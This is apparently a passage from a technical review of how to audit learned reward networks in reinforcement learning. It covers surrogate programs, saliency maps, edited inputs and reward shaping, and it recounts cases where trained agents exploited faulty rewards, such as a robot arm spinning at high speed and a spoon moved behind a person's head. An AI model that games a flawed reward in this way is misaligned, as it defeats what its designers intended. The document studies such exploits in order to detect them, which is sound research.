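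The 98% score at the other end, with very little noise, mostly shows only that the network's answer doesn't flip when the recipes barely change. At that noise level, more than 90% of the copies can have the same label, so a program with one constraint passes if it always predicts that label. The researchers also tested each program only once, at the centre of its region. They left out the 5–10% of queries for which ILASP returned an empty program, but this probably didn't inflate the score. For most of these queries, the network labelled nearly every copy uncertain, and an empty program effectively gives the same answer because it assigns all recipes the same cost.

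The ratings column comes from a separate check, which used participants' ratings of ingredients and preparation methods from 1 to 10. The researchers took each program, replaced its signs and priorities with those implied by the ratings, and measured how often the two versions gave the same answer. Agreement was highest at a noise of 0.1 and lower in the two smallest regions, where fidelity was highest. Fossemò and colleagues suggest that programs for very small regions overfit. If a program penalises browning but the person rated browning 7 out of 10, the network may have learned the wrong preference, or the mismatch could equally be an artefact of a tiny region. Someone auditing the reward can't tell which from the scores.

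Neither kind of program could include a feature that the researchers had removed beforehand. They used principal component analysis to keep the features that contribute most to the variation among recipes, regardless of how those features affect the network. A feature that varies little but strongly affects the network could therefore disappear, much as the robot's speed disappeared from its tree. The programs also used 12 broad ingredient groups where the networks used 36 narrower ones. Fidelity scores did not reveal such losses, and removing features even raised fidelity from 71.6% to 73.7% for the global programs, and from 79.9% to 86.1% for local programs at a noise of 0.1.

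More data did not help the global programs either. Their fidelity fell from 73.7% with 105 training pairs to 65.8% with 190. The larger sample happened to be less similar to the networks' own training data, and the researchers suspect that the networks label unfamiliar pairs less consistently. This would fit the concern that a surrogate is least reliable on the unfamiliar inputs an agent seeks out, but the researchers drew only one sample of each size, so the evidence is weak.

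With 190 training pairs, a global program took 6,802 seconds to learn, and a local program at a noise of 0.1 took 402 seconds. Learning a separate local program for each query is therefore faster for up to 16 queries, and learning one global program is faster beyond that.

### Measuring disagreement

Local methods also disagree with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. A conflict meant a difference in the top features, their order or their signs. Nearly all the interviewees thought the raw scores were not comparable between methods.

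Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare the order of features the user selects. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

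One study compared six local methods on classifiers of tables, text and images. One network predicted the risk scores that the COMPAS program gives to criminal defendants, using seven features. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, was somewhat higher, but it was measured on the top five of the seven features, and two random choices of five would share 71% on average. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. On photographs, LIME and the related method KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

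The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

All six methods are local, so these figures don't measure how often local explanations conflict with global ones. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) finds similar disagreement on the COMPAS data. It also uses simulations to examine whether combining the local rankings gives a valid measure of global importance. For the robot with the gripper, combining these rankings would not give a useful warning. Distance ranks first in at least 95% of the training states, so an average over them hides the 5% where the gripper matters.

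### Why no explanation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace the conflicts to a difference in what the methods approximate. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, plain gradients, occlusion and integrated gradients, all solve a problem of the same form. Each looks for the simple model $g$, from a class $\mathcal G$, that best matches the black box $f$ around an input $x_0$:

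$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal Z$ is its distribution, and $\ell$ is the error. The methods differ in $\mathcal Z$ and $\ell$. Plain gradients use vanishingly small changes, LIME switches off random sets of features, and integrated gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero.

These choices matter even when the black box is linear. For $f(x)=w^\top x$, plain gradients return the weights $w$, while LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. At the robot's exploit, with $d=4$ and $v=100$, the gradient is $(-1,\ 0.05)$ and the multiplied version is $(-4,\ 5)$. They rank the features by magnitude in opposite orders (rank correlation −1), although both are correct. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit of each feature, and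 the multiplied version gives each feature's contribution compared with resting on the target. At the edge of the training data, with $d=4$ and $v=2$, the multiplied version is $(-4,\ 0.1)$ and the rankings agree. In this example, the rankings conflict only at states outside the data, where the conflict serves as a warning.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the class can achieve over all inputs:

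$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x).$$

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. The explanation belongs to $\mathcal G$, so its worst error over all inputs can't be below $d(f,\mathcal G)$, the minimum for the class. Any neighbourhood that contains the worst input therefore has an error at least this large.

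Take the reward $-|x|$ for positions between −1 and 1, with straight lines as the class and absolute difference as the error. The best line is flat at $-\tfrac12$ and is never wrong by more than $\tfrac12$. The line $-x$ fits perfectly at positive positions, so the theorem guarantees an error of at least $\tfrac12$ somewhere else, and at $x=-1$ the error is 2.

The proof does not require the original neighbourhood to be small, so it also covers a global surrogate fitted to all the training data. But the theorem can't be used to find where the large error is, or to tell whether an agent can get there. When the class contains the black box, as with the robot's linear reward, $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is zero and the theorem is uninformative.

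Using a network that predicts life expectancy, Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked as least important, expecting the prediction to change little. Methods that switch features off or shrink the input did best when the researchers set those features to zero, while plain and smoothed gradients did best when they added random noise instead. They conclude that which method does best depends largely on the choice of test. A method for auditing rewards should therefore be tested on changes like those an agent will make, such as large increases in speed.

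A smaller neighbourhood makes a simple fit easier, but it can increase the risk of overfitting when a method learns all its local explanations from one fixed sample. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) analyses such methods and includes a term for the complexity of the whole set of explanations, which should grow as neighbourhoods shrink and overlap less. The risk is smaller for a reward network that an auditor can query on new inputs at will.

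### When the global explanation is easier to compute

One might expect a single input to be easier to explain than a whole model. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, give a setting where the opposite holds. Their result concerns classifiers with two possible labels, not reward functions. An explanation is a set $K$ of at most $k$ features. Its local relevance at an input $x$ is the probability that a random input $z$ gets the same label as $x$, given that they match on $K$:

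$$\Pr_z\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\ \big|\ z_K=x_K\bigr].$$

The global relevance is the average of this over random inputs $x$. Earlier work had shown that finding the best set at one input is intractable in general, even for decision trees. Koriche and Bounia give an algorithm for the global problem that only needs to query the classifier. With high probability, it finds a set whose relevance is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. For fixed $k$, $\epsilon$ and number of values per feature, its running time is polynomial in the number of features.

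A set of features can have high global relevance and still have low local relevance in a small region. Suppose the gripper example is a classifier, with distance divided into 20 equal bins and the gripper open half the time and closed half the time. Distance alone determines the label in 19 bins, and the gripper alone determines it in the bin nearest the target. The set containing only distance then has a global relevance of $0.95+0.05\times0.5=0.975$, but its local relevance in the nearest bin is 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

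The theorem also assumes that features take a limited number of values and vary independently, with every combination possible. The result doesn't apply directly to reward functions, because rewards are numbers and the features of a physical state usually depend on one another.

### Formulas instead of trees

Nobody appears to have published a closed-form formula distilled from a reward network. The nearest example distills a policy network. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) samples states that an agent stored during training and uses an evolutionary search to find formulas that imitate the agent's policy. The search allows only basic arithmetic, limits the number of operations, and returns several formulas of different lengths, so the user can choose between a short one and a more accurate one. Adding functions such as tanh made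 the formulas more complex without clearly improving performance.

The same procedure could be applied to a reward network with little change. Sampling from an agent's stored states, rather than from preference data, would include the high speeds at which the robot's reward goes wrong. But it would require training an agent first, and by then the agent may already have found the exploit that the formula would explain.

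Other researchers have built readable functions without imitating a network. *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues, 2019) searches for formulas for the value function, which gives the expected total future reward from each state. The formulas performed well with far fewer parameters than neural networks. *GRACE* uses language models in an evolutionary search to write a reward function as code, based on expert demonstrations. The agent trains on this code, so an auditor can read the reward function itself and doesn't need a surrogate.

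## Saliency maps and edited inputs in gridworld and Atari rewards

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues examined reward networks directly, without a surrogate, using small networks and simple games. They trained each network by regression on the true reward, using transitions from an expert agent. This should give a more accurate reward than training on noisy human preferences, so poor labels can't explain the errors they found.

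### A gridworld reward that penalises visible goals

The first game, CoinFlipGoal, takes place on a grid of 11 by 11 squares. The agent gets a reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 for anything else. At the start of each episode, the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The network's input is a pair of greyscale images of the grid, showing the state $s$ before a move and the state $s'$ after it.

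The game's code finds the goal blocks in $s$ and gives a reward of 1 if the agent covers one of them in $s'$. Michaud and colleagues computed gradient saliency maps for six transitions and found that the gradient was far larger for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$. This surprised them because the agent hides the goal when it covers it, so $s'$ alone does not show where the goal was. They guessed that the network instead outputs 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in $s'$, and 1 otherwise.

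In CoinFlipGoal the two rules always agree, since the goal disappears only when the agent stands on it. To tell them apart, the researchers hand-drew three transitions that the game cannot produce and ran the network on them.

| Edited transition | True reward | Guessed rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
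| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Large negative number |

The first two outputs fit the guess, but the third fits only in part because the guessed rule gives 0 there. Michaud and colleagues therefore describe the network as giving negative reward for visible goals rather than positive reward for their absence. The saliency maps alone could not have settled this because they don't show the sign of an effect.

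Both tools are local, but the rule they led to applies to every input, so it is a global explanation. Nobody measured its fidelity beyond the three edits.

### An exploit that nobody tested

Michaud and colleagues used the rule to predict an exploit. Suppose the game contained an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it. The learned reward would draw the agent to this object, because no goal would be visible afterwards, but the true return would be 0. The researchers did not build this version of the game, so they did not test the prediction.

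The argument also depends on the layout. If there is only one goal and episodes continue after the agent reaches it, an agent that stays there keeps the goal hidden and collects a reward of 1 at every step, just as it would after deleting the goal, so the object would be the better target only if it were nearer. With two goals, the object would clearly be better because the agent can hide only one goal at a time.

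The researchers built TwoGoals, a game with goals in both corners but without the object. The network's outputs changed a great deal, to about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. The true rewards are 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. Even so, agents trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward.

### The score display in Seaquest

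For Atari games, the network received the four latest frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, and predicted whether the player had just scored. Objects in these games cover blocks of neighbouring pixels, so Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps, which blur one region at a time. They also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and two other methods, but these all performed poorly in their setting.

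In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the maps were brightest around the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine shooting game, they were brightest on the score display. Seaquest updates the score in the same step as it gives the reward, so the network can detect that a point was scored from a change in the score's pixels, without recognising any digits. Breakout updates its score one step after giving the reward.

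The researchers then erased the score from the screen. The Breakout network still gave correct outputs, but the Seaquest network's outputs became much noisier, so the maps had correctly shown which reward depended on the display. To test whether this affected behaviour, the researchers trained agents for 10 million steps with and without the score, using learned rewards from networks trained with the score visible.

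| Game | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Removing the score lowered the Seaquest agent's return, but its return relative to an agent trained on the true reward rose from 41% to 58%. The Breakout agent's relative return fell slightly, although its reward had not changed. If the maps predicted harm, relative return should have fallen most in Seaquest. These comparisons are rough because removing the score also changes the agent's own input. Agents trained on the true reward lost 28% of their return in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest. The paper also gives only one figure for each condition, with no measure of spread.

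Researchers already knew that a learned reward could use the visible score as a shortcut. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven of their Atari games in 2017. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which learned rewards from 12 ranked demonstrations per game, masked the score and the number of lives, and in Seaquest also the oxygen meter and the count of rescued divers. It included occlusion maps of the learned rewards, a year before Michaud and colleagues described their own work as, to their knowledge, the first of its kind. With the displays masked, the Seaquest maps were brightest on nearby enemies and the player's submarine.

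The same 2019 experiments show that a sensible map does not guarantee a useful reward. In the maze game Hero, the maps highlighted the player's character, an explosion and a wall the player should have blown up, all of which matter in the game. Agents trained on that reward scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. The maps can't show whether the reward or the agent's training was at fault.

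### Why large changes in output can be harmless

Michaud and colleagues consider false alarms the main limitation of their methods. Saliency maps and edited inputs show every change in the reward's output, including many that don't affect the best policy. Conversely, a small change that swaps the rewards of the best and second-best states can completely alter the agent's behaviour.

One harmless change is rescaling. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the policies keep their order. The other is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

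$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the first state's potential remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent does not choose where it starts, so all policies' returns shift by the same amount. If episodes can end, the final state must have a potential of 0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits the result to a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues. The result holds in every environment, whatever the agent's actions lead to.

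The learned reward in TwoGoals was roughly the true reward scaled down, with a constant subtracted. These two changes probably account for the good behaviour there. In a game that never ends, subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward is potential shaping with $\Phi=c/(1-\gamma)$ in all states.

A constructed two-state example shows how shaping changes a saliency map. Let $x=0$ in state A and $x=1$ in state B. At each step the agent can stay or move to the other state, and $\gamma=0.9$. The true reward is 1 for any transition that ends in B, so $R=x'$. State A has a potential of 0, and the table covers three potentials for B.

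| Potential of B | Reward | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Gradient for $x$ | Gradient for $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x'$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −10/9 | $\tfrac{10}{9}x$ | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 10 | $10(x'-x)$ | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

Under all three rewards, the best policy is to go to B and stay there, which earns a return of 10 from A. But the first saliency map is bright only for the next state, the second is bright only for the current state, and the third is equally bright for both. Rescaling is less of a problem, because multiplying the first reward by 100 makes its map 100 times brighter but leaves the pattern unchanged.

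A saliency map that is dark for the current state, as in the gridworld, is therefore weak evidence that the reward is wrong. The evidence that the gridworld network used the wrong rule came from the edited inputs. Shaping causes the same problem for global explanations, since a decision tree would split on $x'$ for the first reward, on $x$ for the second and on both for the third.

How much shaping to expect depends on the kind of data. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole trajectories can't reveal shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state, even with unlimited data, so a network trained on them could include any amount of it. However, comparisons of fragments of any length, down to single transitions, determine the reward of every possible transition. Both results assume that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

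The same alarm can also be false in one environment and true in another. Skalse and colleagues define another harmless change, $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. Transitions that can't happen have no weight in that average, so their rewards can take any value. In CoinFlipGoal, an uncovered goal is always visible, so the network's reward for a grid without goals makes no difference. If the environment had an object that deletes goals, such grids would be possible and their reward would matter a great deal.

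They prove that a learned reward can be equivalent to the true reward in training and still, in a new environment, assign any expected reward at all to each state and action whose consequences differ from those in training. This misalignment does not affect an agent's behaviour in the training environment, so an auditor has to know where the agent will operate to decide whether an alarm is false.

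### Simplifying a reward before explaining it

Jenner and Gleave responded to the false alarms in 2022 by adding a step before the explanation. Among all the rewards that potential shaping can produce from the learned reward $r$, they look for the one that is easiest to read:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ J\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\bigr).$$

The cost $J$ is low for readable rewards. They tried two costs, one for sparsity and one for smoothness:

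$$J_{\text{sparse}}=\mathbb E\bigl[f(r_t)\bigr],\qquad J_{\text{smooth}}=\mathbb E\bigl[f(r_{t+1}-r_t)\bigr],$$

where $f(x)$ is either $|x|$ or $\log(1+|x|)$. A sparse reward is close to zero on most transitions, so a reader can concentrate on the few exceptions. A smooth reward changes little from step to step, so a reader can follow its trend. The potential is a table of numbers in the gridworld and usually a small neural network elsewhere, and gradient descent adjusts it to lower the cost. The method needs only the learned reward's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. Jenner and Gleave left the scale alone because their plots could display rewards of any size.

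In the two-state example, with $f(x)=|x|$ and equal weight on the four transitions, a single reward minimizes the sparsity cost. It is −0.53 for staying in A, +0.53 for staying in B and 0 for moving. Minimizing the cost turns all three rewards in the table into this one, so their saliency maps would now agree. The shared map gives both states equal weight, whereas the map of the original $x'$ shows only the next state, so the simplest equivalent reward may not be the one the designer wrote.

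Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on rewards they had modified. On a 10 by 10 grid, one reward gave 1 at a goal in the top right corner and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They shaped each with the distance to the goal, with the negative of that distance, and with random potentials. In every case the method recovered something close to the original. In mountain car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant after two simple shapings, but only simplified the reward after a third, more complex one.

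Learned rewards were harder to simplify. In the gridworld, the reward learned from synthetic preference comparisons stayed very noisy, although the goal became somewhat easier to see. A reward learned from demonstrations was even further from the true one, and no shaping could make the two match. In mountain car, two rewards learned from synthetic preferences became clearly simpler, especially when the preferences came from a shaped reward, but some noise remained. Since the method produced clean curves from shaped versions of the true reward, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably comes from real errors in the learned rewards.

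If that is right, preprocessing separates harmless shaping from possible errors. It would also keep the error in Michaud and colleagues' gridworld reward visible, because shaping never changes the best policy in any environment and so can't account for a reward for deleting goals. But noise limits the benefit of removing shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) compares ways of measuring the distance between two rewards as random noise grows. Measures that first remove shaping perform better than one that compares the raw rewards when there is no noise, but all of them perform about equally when noise is heavy.

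Trees and other global surrogates probably gain the most from preprocessing. On the 10 by 10 grid, a tree needs only three leaves to represent the goal reward, splitting once on the row and once on the column. After random shaping, nearly all of the 460 possible moves and stays have different rewards, so an exact tree would need about 460 leaves. Jenner and Gleave did not fit any trees, but they contrast their method with Russell and Santos's surrogate, which is usually not equivalent to the reward it imitates.

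The benefit for local explanations is less certain. The sparsity cost makes rewards small, but their gradients may still be large or complicated. For saliency maps, Jenner and Gleave suggest minimising the gradients instead, but they do not test this. In mountain car, the researchers fitted the potential to the same expert trajectories that they plotted. For an edited input far from these trajectories, the potential is an extrapolation and could add large, meaningless numbers. The states where an exploit occurs may also be far from the expert trajectories, in which case the plots would not include them.

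Recent work still chooses one reward to represent all its shaped versions. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that must perform well under a set of possible rewards, so that the set doesn't contain several shaped versions of the same objective.

### Testing what saliency maps suggest

Most saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning explain agents rather than reward functions, and the best-known test of these maps also examined agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps of Atari agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence, which supported the claim in each case. For example, one map suggested that a Ms.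 Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, and the agent did ignore an extra pellet placed right beside it.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own with ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers move objects and change the score. The game draws the new screen after each change, so the image stays consistent with the game's rules, whereas a blurred patch or grey mask creates an image that the game would never show. They repeated each test with three kinds of saliency map.

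The first hypothesis was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the gaps that let the ball get behind the bricks. The maps were bright around a tunnel. If the hypothesis were true, they should have stayed bright there when the researchers moved the wall of bricks sideways. Instead, the brightness faded when the wall moved left and grew when it moved right. It also changed when the researchers mirrored the scene, so it depended at least partly on where the tunnel was on the screen.

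The second concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's character. The researchers hypothesized that the agent used the score to guide its route. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes worsened the agent's play, and the resets and random numbers worsened it most. The agent did depend on the score, as the maps suggested. But the maps looked much the same under all four changes, and changes in their brightness barely correlated with changes in the agent's performance (coefficients from −0.10 to 0.29).

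The third hypothesis was that the Amidar agent watched for enemies close to it. Across 1,000 frames, an enemy's brightness in the saliency map had at most a weak correlation with its distance from the player. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

Only the second hypothesis was partly right: the map showed that the score mattered, but not how. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but can't be relied on as explanations. Michaud and colleagues used their maps for exploration. Testing is also easier for a reward network than for an agent, because it only requires running the network once on the edited input, without playing out the game.

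### Work since 2025

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning are still used mainly as exploratory tools, and tries to make them more systematic by measuring how an agent's maps change. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that nobody can check whether a map is correct, because nobody knows how a trained network really works. They rebuilt the Atari console, whose workings are fully known, as a test object that gradients can pass through. Their version exactly reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 supported games. So far they have shown only that gradients can trace a joystick's effect on the screen, and they have not used the console to check explanations of a reward.

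The closest successor to the edited inputs of 2020 is *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studied Robometer, a reward network that scores a robot's performance from eight video frames and a written instruction. In the main task, the instruction was to open the middle one of several drawers. Training on Robometer raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own measure of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6 points.

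Robometer looked accurate beforehand because it scored the success higher in 85% of pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was still high because most failed attempts achieved very little and scored low.

Luo and colleagues predict the exploit by comparing scores. Many training methods penalise the agent for moving away from its initial policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy produces each trajectory $\tau$ with probability

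$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for the outcomes it competes with. At the start, attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the rule predicts more of them. The rule predicted correctly in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In a cube-stacking task, it flagged one of three arrangements. Training then increased the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

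This check avoids the false alarms that Michaud and colleagues encountered. Shaping adds the same amount to all trajectories from a given starting state, and rescaling keeps their order, so neither can change how outcomes from that state rank.

The researchers also edited the input by moving every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its original place in the simulator after each attempt. They then rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new video. The average score for opening the wrong drawer dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, so most of the original score had come from moving the wrong object. Using the edited score as the reward removed the exploit. Wrong-drawer attempts rose no more than they did when the reward was the simulator's own measure, and wrong stacks disappeared.

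The check is of limited use for unforeseen exploits because someone has to specify the bad outcome in advance, and the untrained robot has to produce it sometimes, as it did in 14% of attempts with the drawers. In the gridworld, the check could not have flagged the goal-deleting object unless the initial agent had occasionally touched it.

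## Saliency maps of robot rewards that agents exploited

An exploit is harder to predict when nobody has identified the bad outcome in advance. Tien and colleagues studied three such cases. They learned reward networks for simulated robots from preferences, trained agents on those networks, and used saliency maps to work out why the agents behaved badly.

### High test accuracy, bad behaviour

In Reacher, an arm with two joints should move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm should bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it should scratch a spot on a person's arm. The true rewards are known, so the researchers could generate preferences automatically. They recorded 324 trajectories of an expert agent, replacing from none to all of its actions with random ones. Comparing every pair of trajectories by true reward gave 52,326 preferences. They trained a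 small network on these preferences, then trained a new agent for a million steps with the network's output as its reward.

The table compares this agent with one trained on the true reward. Test accuracy is the share of comparisons the network got right, out of 1,770 drawn from 60 unseen trajectories.

| Task | Test accuracy | Agent trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
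| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1.3% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward ranks the bad agent above the good one. The bad agents had maximised the reward they were given, so the fault lay in the reward. The same comparison can also show that an agent's training was at fault. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the agent trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward, while the agent trained on the learned reward scored only 191 and had evidently trained badly.

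More data did not reliably improve the agent's performance. As the number of Reacher comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.2% and then 96.6%, but the agent's true return rose from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7. In Feeding, the success rate rose with more data, from 5.7% to 60.3%.

A formula from Luo and colleagues helps explain how a reward can pass an accuracy test and still fail. Let $A_{S,F}$ be the probability that the reward scores a random success above a random failure. If the failures consist of exploits $W$ and ordinary failures $N$, then

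$$A_{S,F}=\lambda A_{S,W}+(1-\lambda)A_{S,N},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of exploits among the failures. Tien and colleagues' test trajectories came from the same noisy expert as the training data, and this expert never spun the Reacher arm at high speed. With no exploits in the test set, $\lambda$ is zero and the result doesn't depend on how the reward scores them.

### What the gradients showed

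The saliency maps show the signed gradient of the reward with respect to each input at every step of a trajectory. Tien and colleagues paired them with maps of how much each input varied over the trajectory, measured, for instance, by its range.

The true reward in Reacher is

$$R=-\lVert d\rVert-\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the tip's position minus the target's and $a$ is the pair of torques that the agent applies to the joints. Joint speed does not appear in it. In the training data, however, high speed went slightly with high reward, and the network learned a slight positive gradient for the speeds of both joints. The agent folded its arm and spun it so fast that this small gradient produced a large reward, as in the worked example of a robot circling its target. The network correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both.

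In Feeding, the network wrongly rewarded movement in one fixed direction, as the learned reward $-x$ did in the worked example. Its gradient with respect to one component of the difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions was positive and nearly constant, because most low-reward training states were on one side of the mouth, in front of the face. The gradient stayed positive after the spoon passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

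In Itch Scratching, the network again rewarded signed differences in position instead of closeness. It also gave too much weight to the two action components that drive the last two joints of the arm. The robot turned the end of its arm in circles while trying to keep the tool near the itch.

The gradients in Itch Scratching also stayed roughly constant over time. They should have varied, because the true reward for a scratch depends on whether the tool touches the right area, far enough from the previous contact, without pressing too hard. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Adding an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance.

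A gradient that stays constant along a trajectory connects the local and global explanations, because the reward is then close to linear along that trajectory and one short formula describes it. A linear function of position has no peak, so it can't reward stopping at a mouth or an itch. A reader could spot that problem in the formula without knowing what the agent will do.

### What the maps could have shown beforehand

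Tien and colleagues made each map from a trajectory of the agent that had already trained on the learned reward. The maps therefore explain exploits the researchers had already seen, and are not evidence that anyone could have predicted them from maps alone. But some of the errors were visible in advance, and others would have been easy to dismiss.

An auditor can spot a gradient with the wrong sign in advance by looking at a suitable state. In Feeding, the gradient should be negative when the spoon is behind the mouth, but a map made only from states with the spoon in front of the face would look correct. In Itch Scratching, the true reward penalises the size of the action, so the gradient for an action component should be negative whenever that component is positive. The training data contained many random actions, so an auditor could probably have found this error without training an agent.

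Whether a gradient's sign is correct depends on the input's value. Tien and colleagues list positive gradients for the position difference $d_y$ and for the torque $a_2$ at the second joint as two further errors in Reacher. The true reward's gradients for these inputs are $-d_y/\lVert d\rVert$ and $-2a_2$. Each is positive when its input is negative, so a positive gradient is an error only at steps where the input is not negative.

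Joint speed is the harder case. The reward's gradient with respect to joint speed should be zero everywhere, so a map made from any training state could have shown an error. But the error was slight and easy to ignore, as in the worked example. It became serious only because of the range of speeds, which the researchers took from the spinning agent's trajectory. An auditor without that trajectory could keep the arm folded in the simulator and raise the joint speed while watching the reward.

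Such edits are best made in the simulator, because the inputs depend on one another. The Feeding network, for example, receives the spoon's position, its previous position, and the difference between its position and the mouth's as separate inputs.

Tien and colleagues did not fit a tree or formula to any of these networks. A surrogate fitted to the training data would probably have dropped the small speed term, as the 16-leaf tree did in the worked example. In Feeding, a surrogate might have shown that the reward rises with the signed difference, but it would have had few low-reward states behind the mouth to learn from.

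### The distance to the true reward depends on where one measures it

Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true ones, using EPIC. This distance from Gleave and colleagues first changes each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr].$$

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and the bracketed terms cancel any potential shaping. The distance is then

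$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The distance can also raise false alarms: *STARC* proves that some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies identically.

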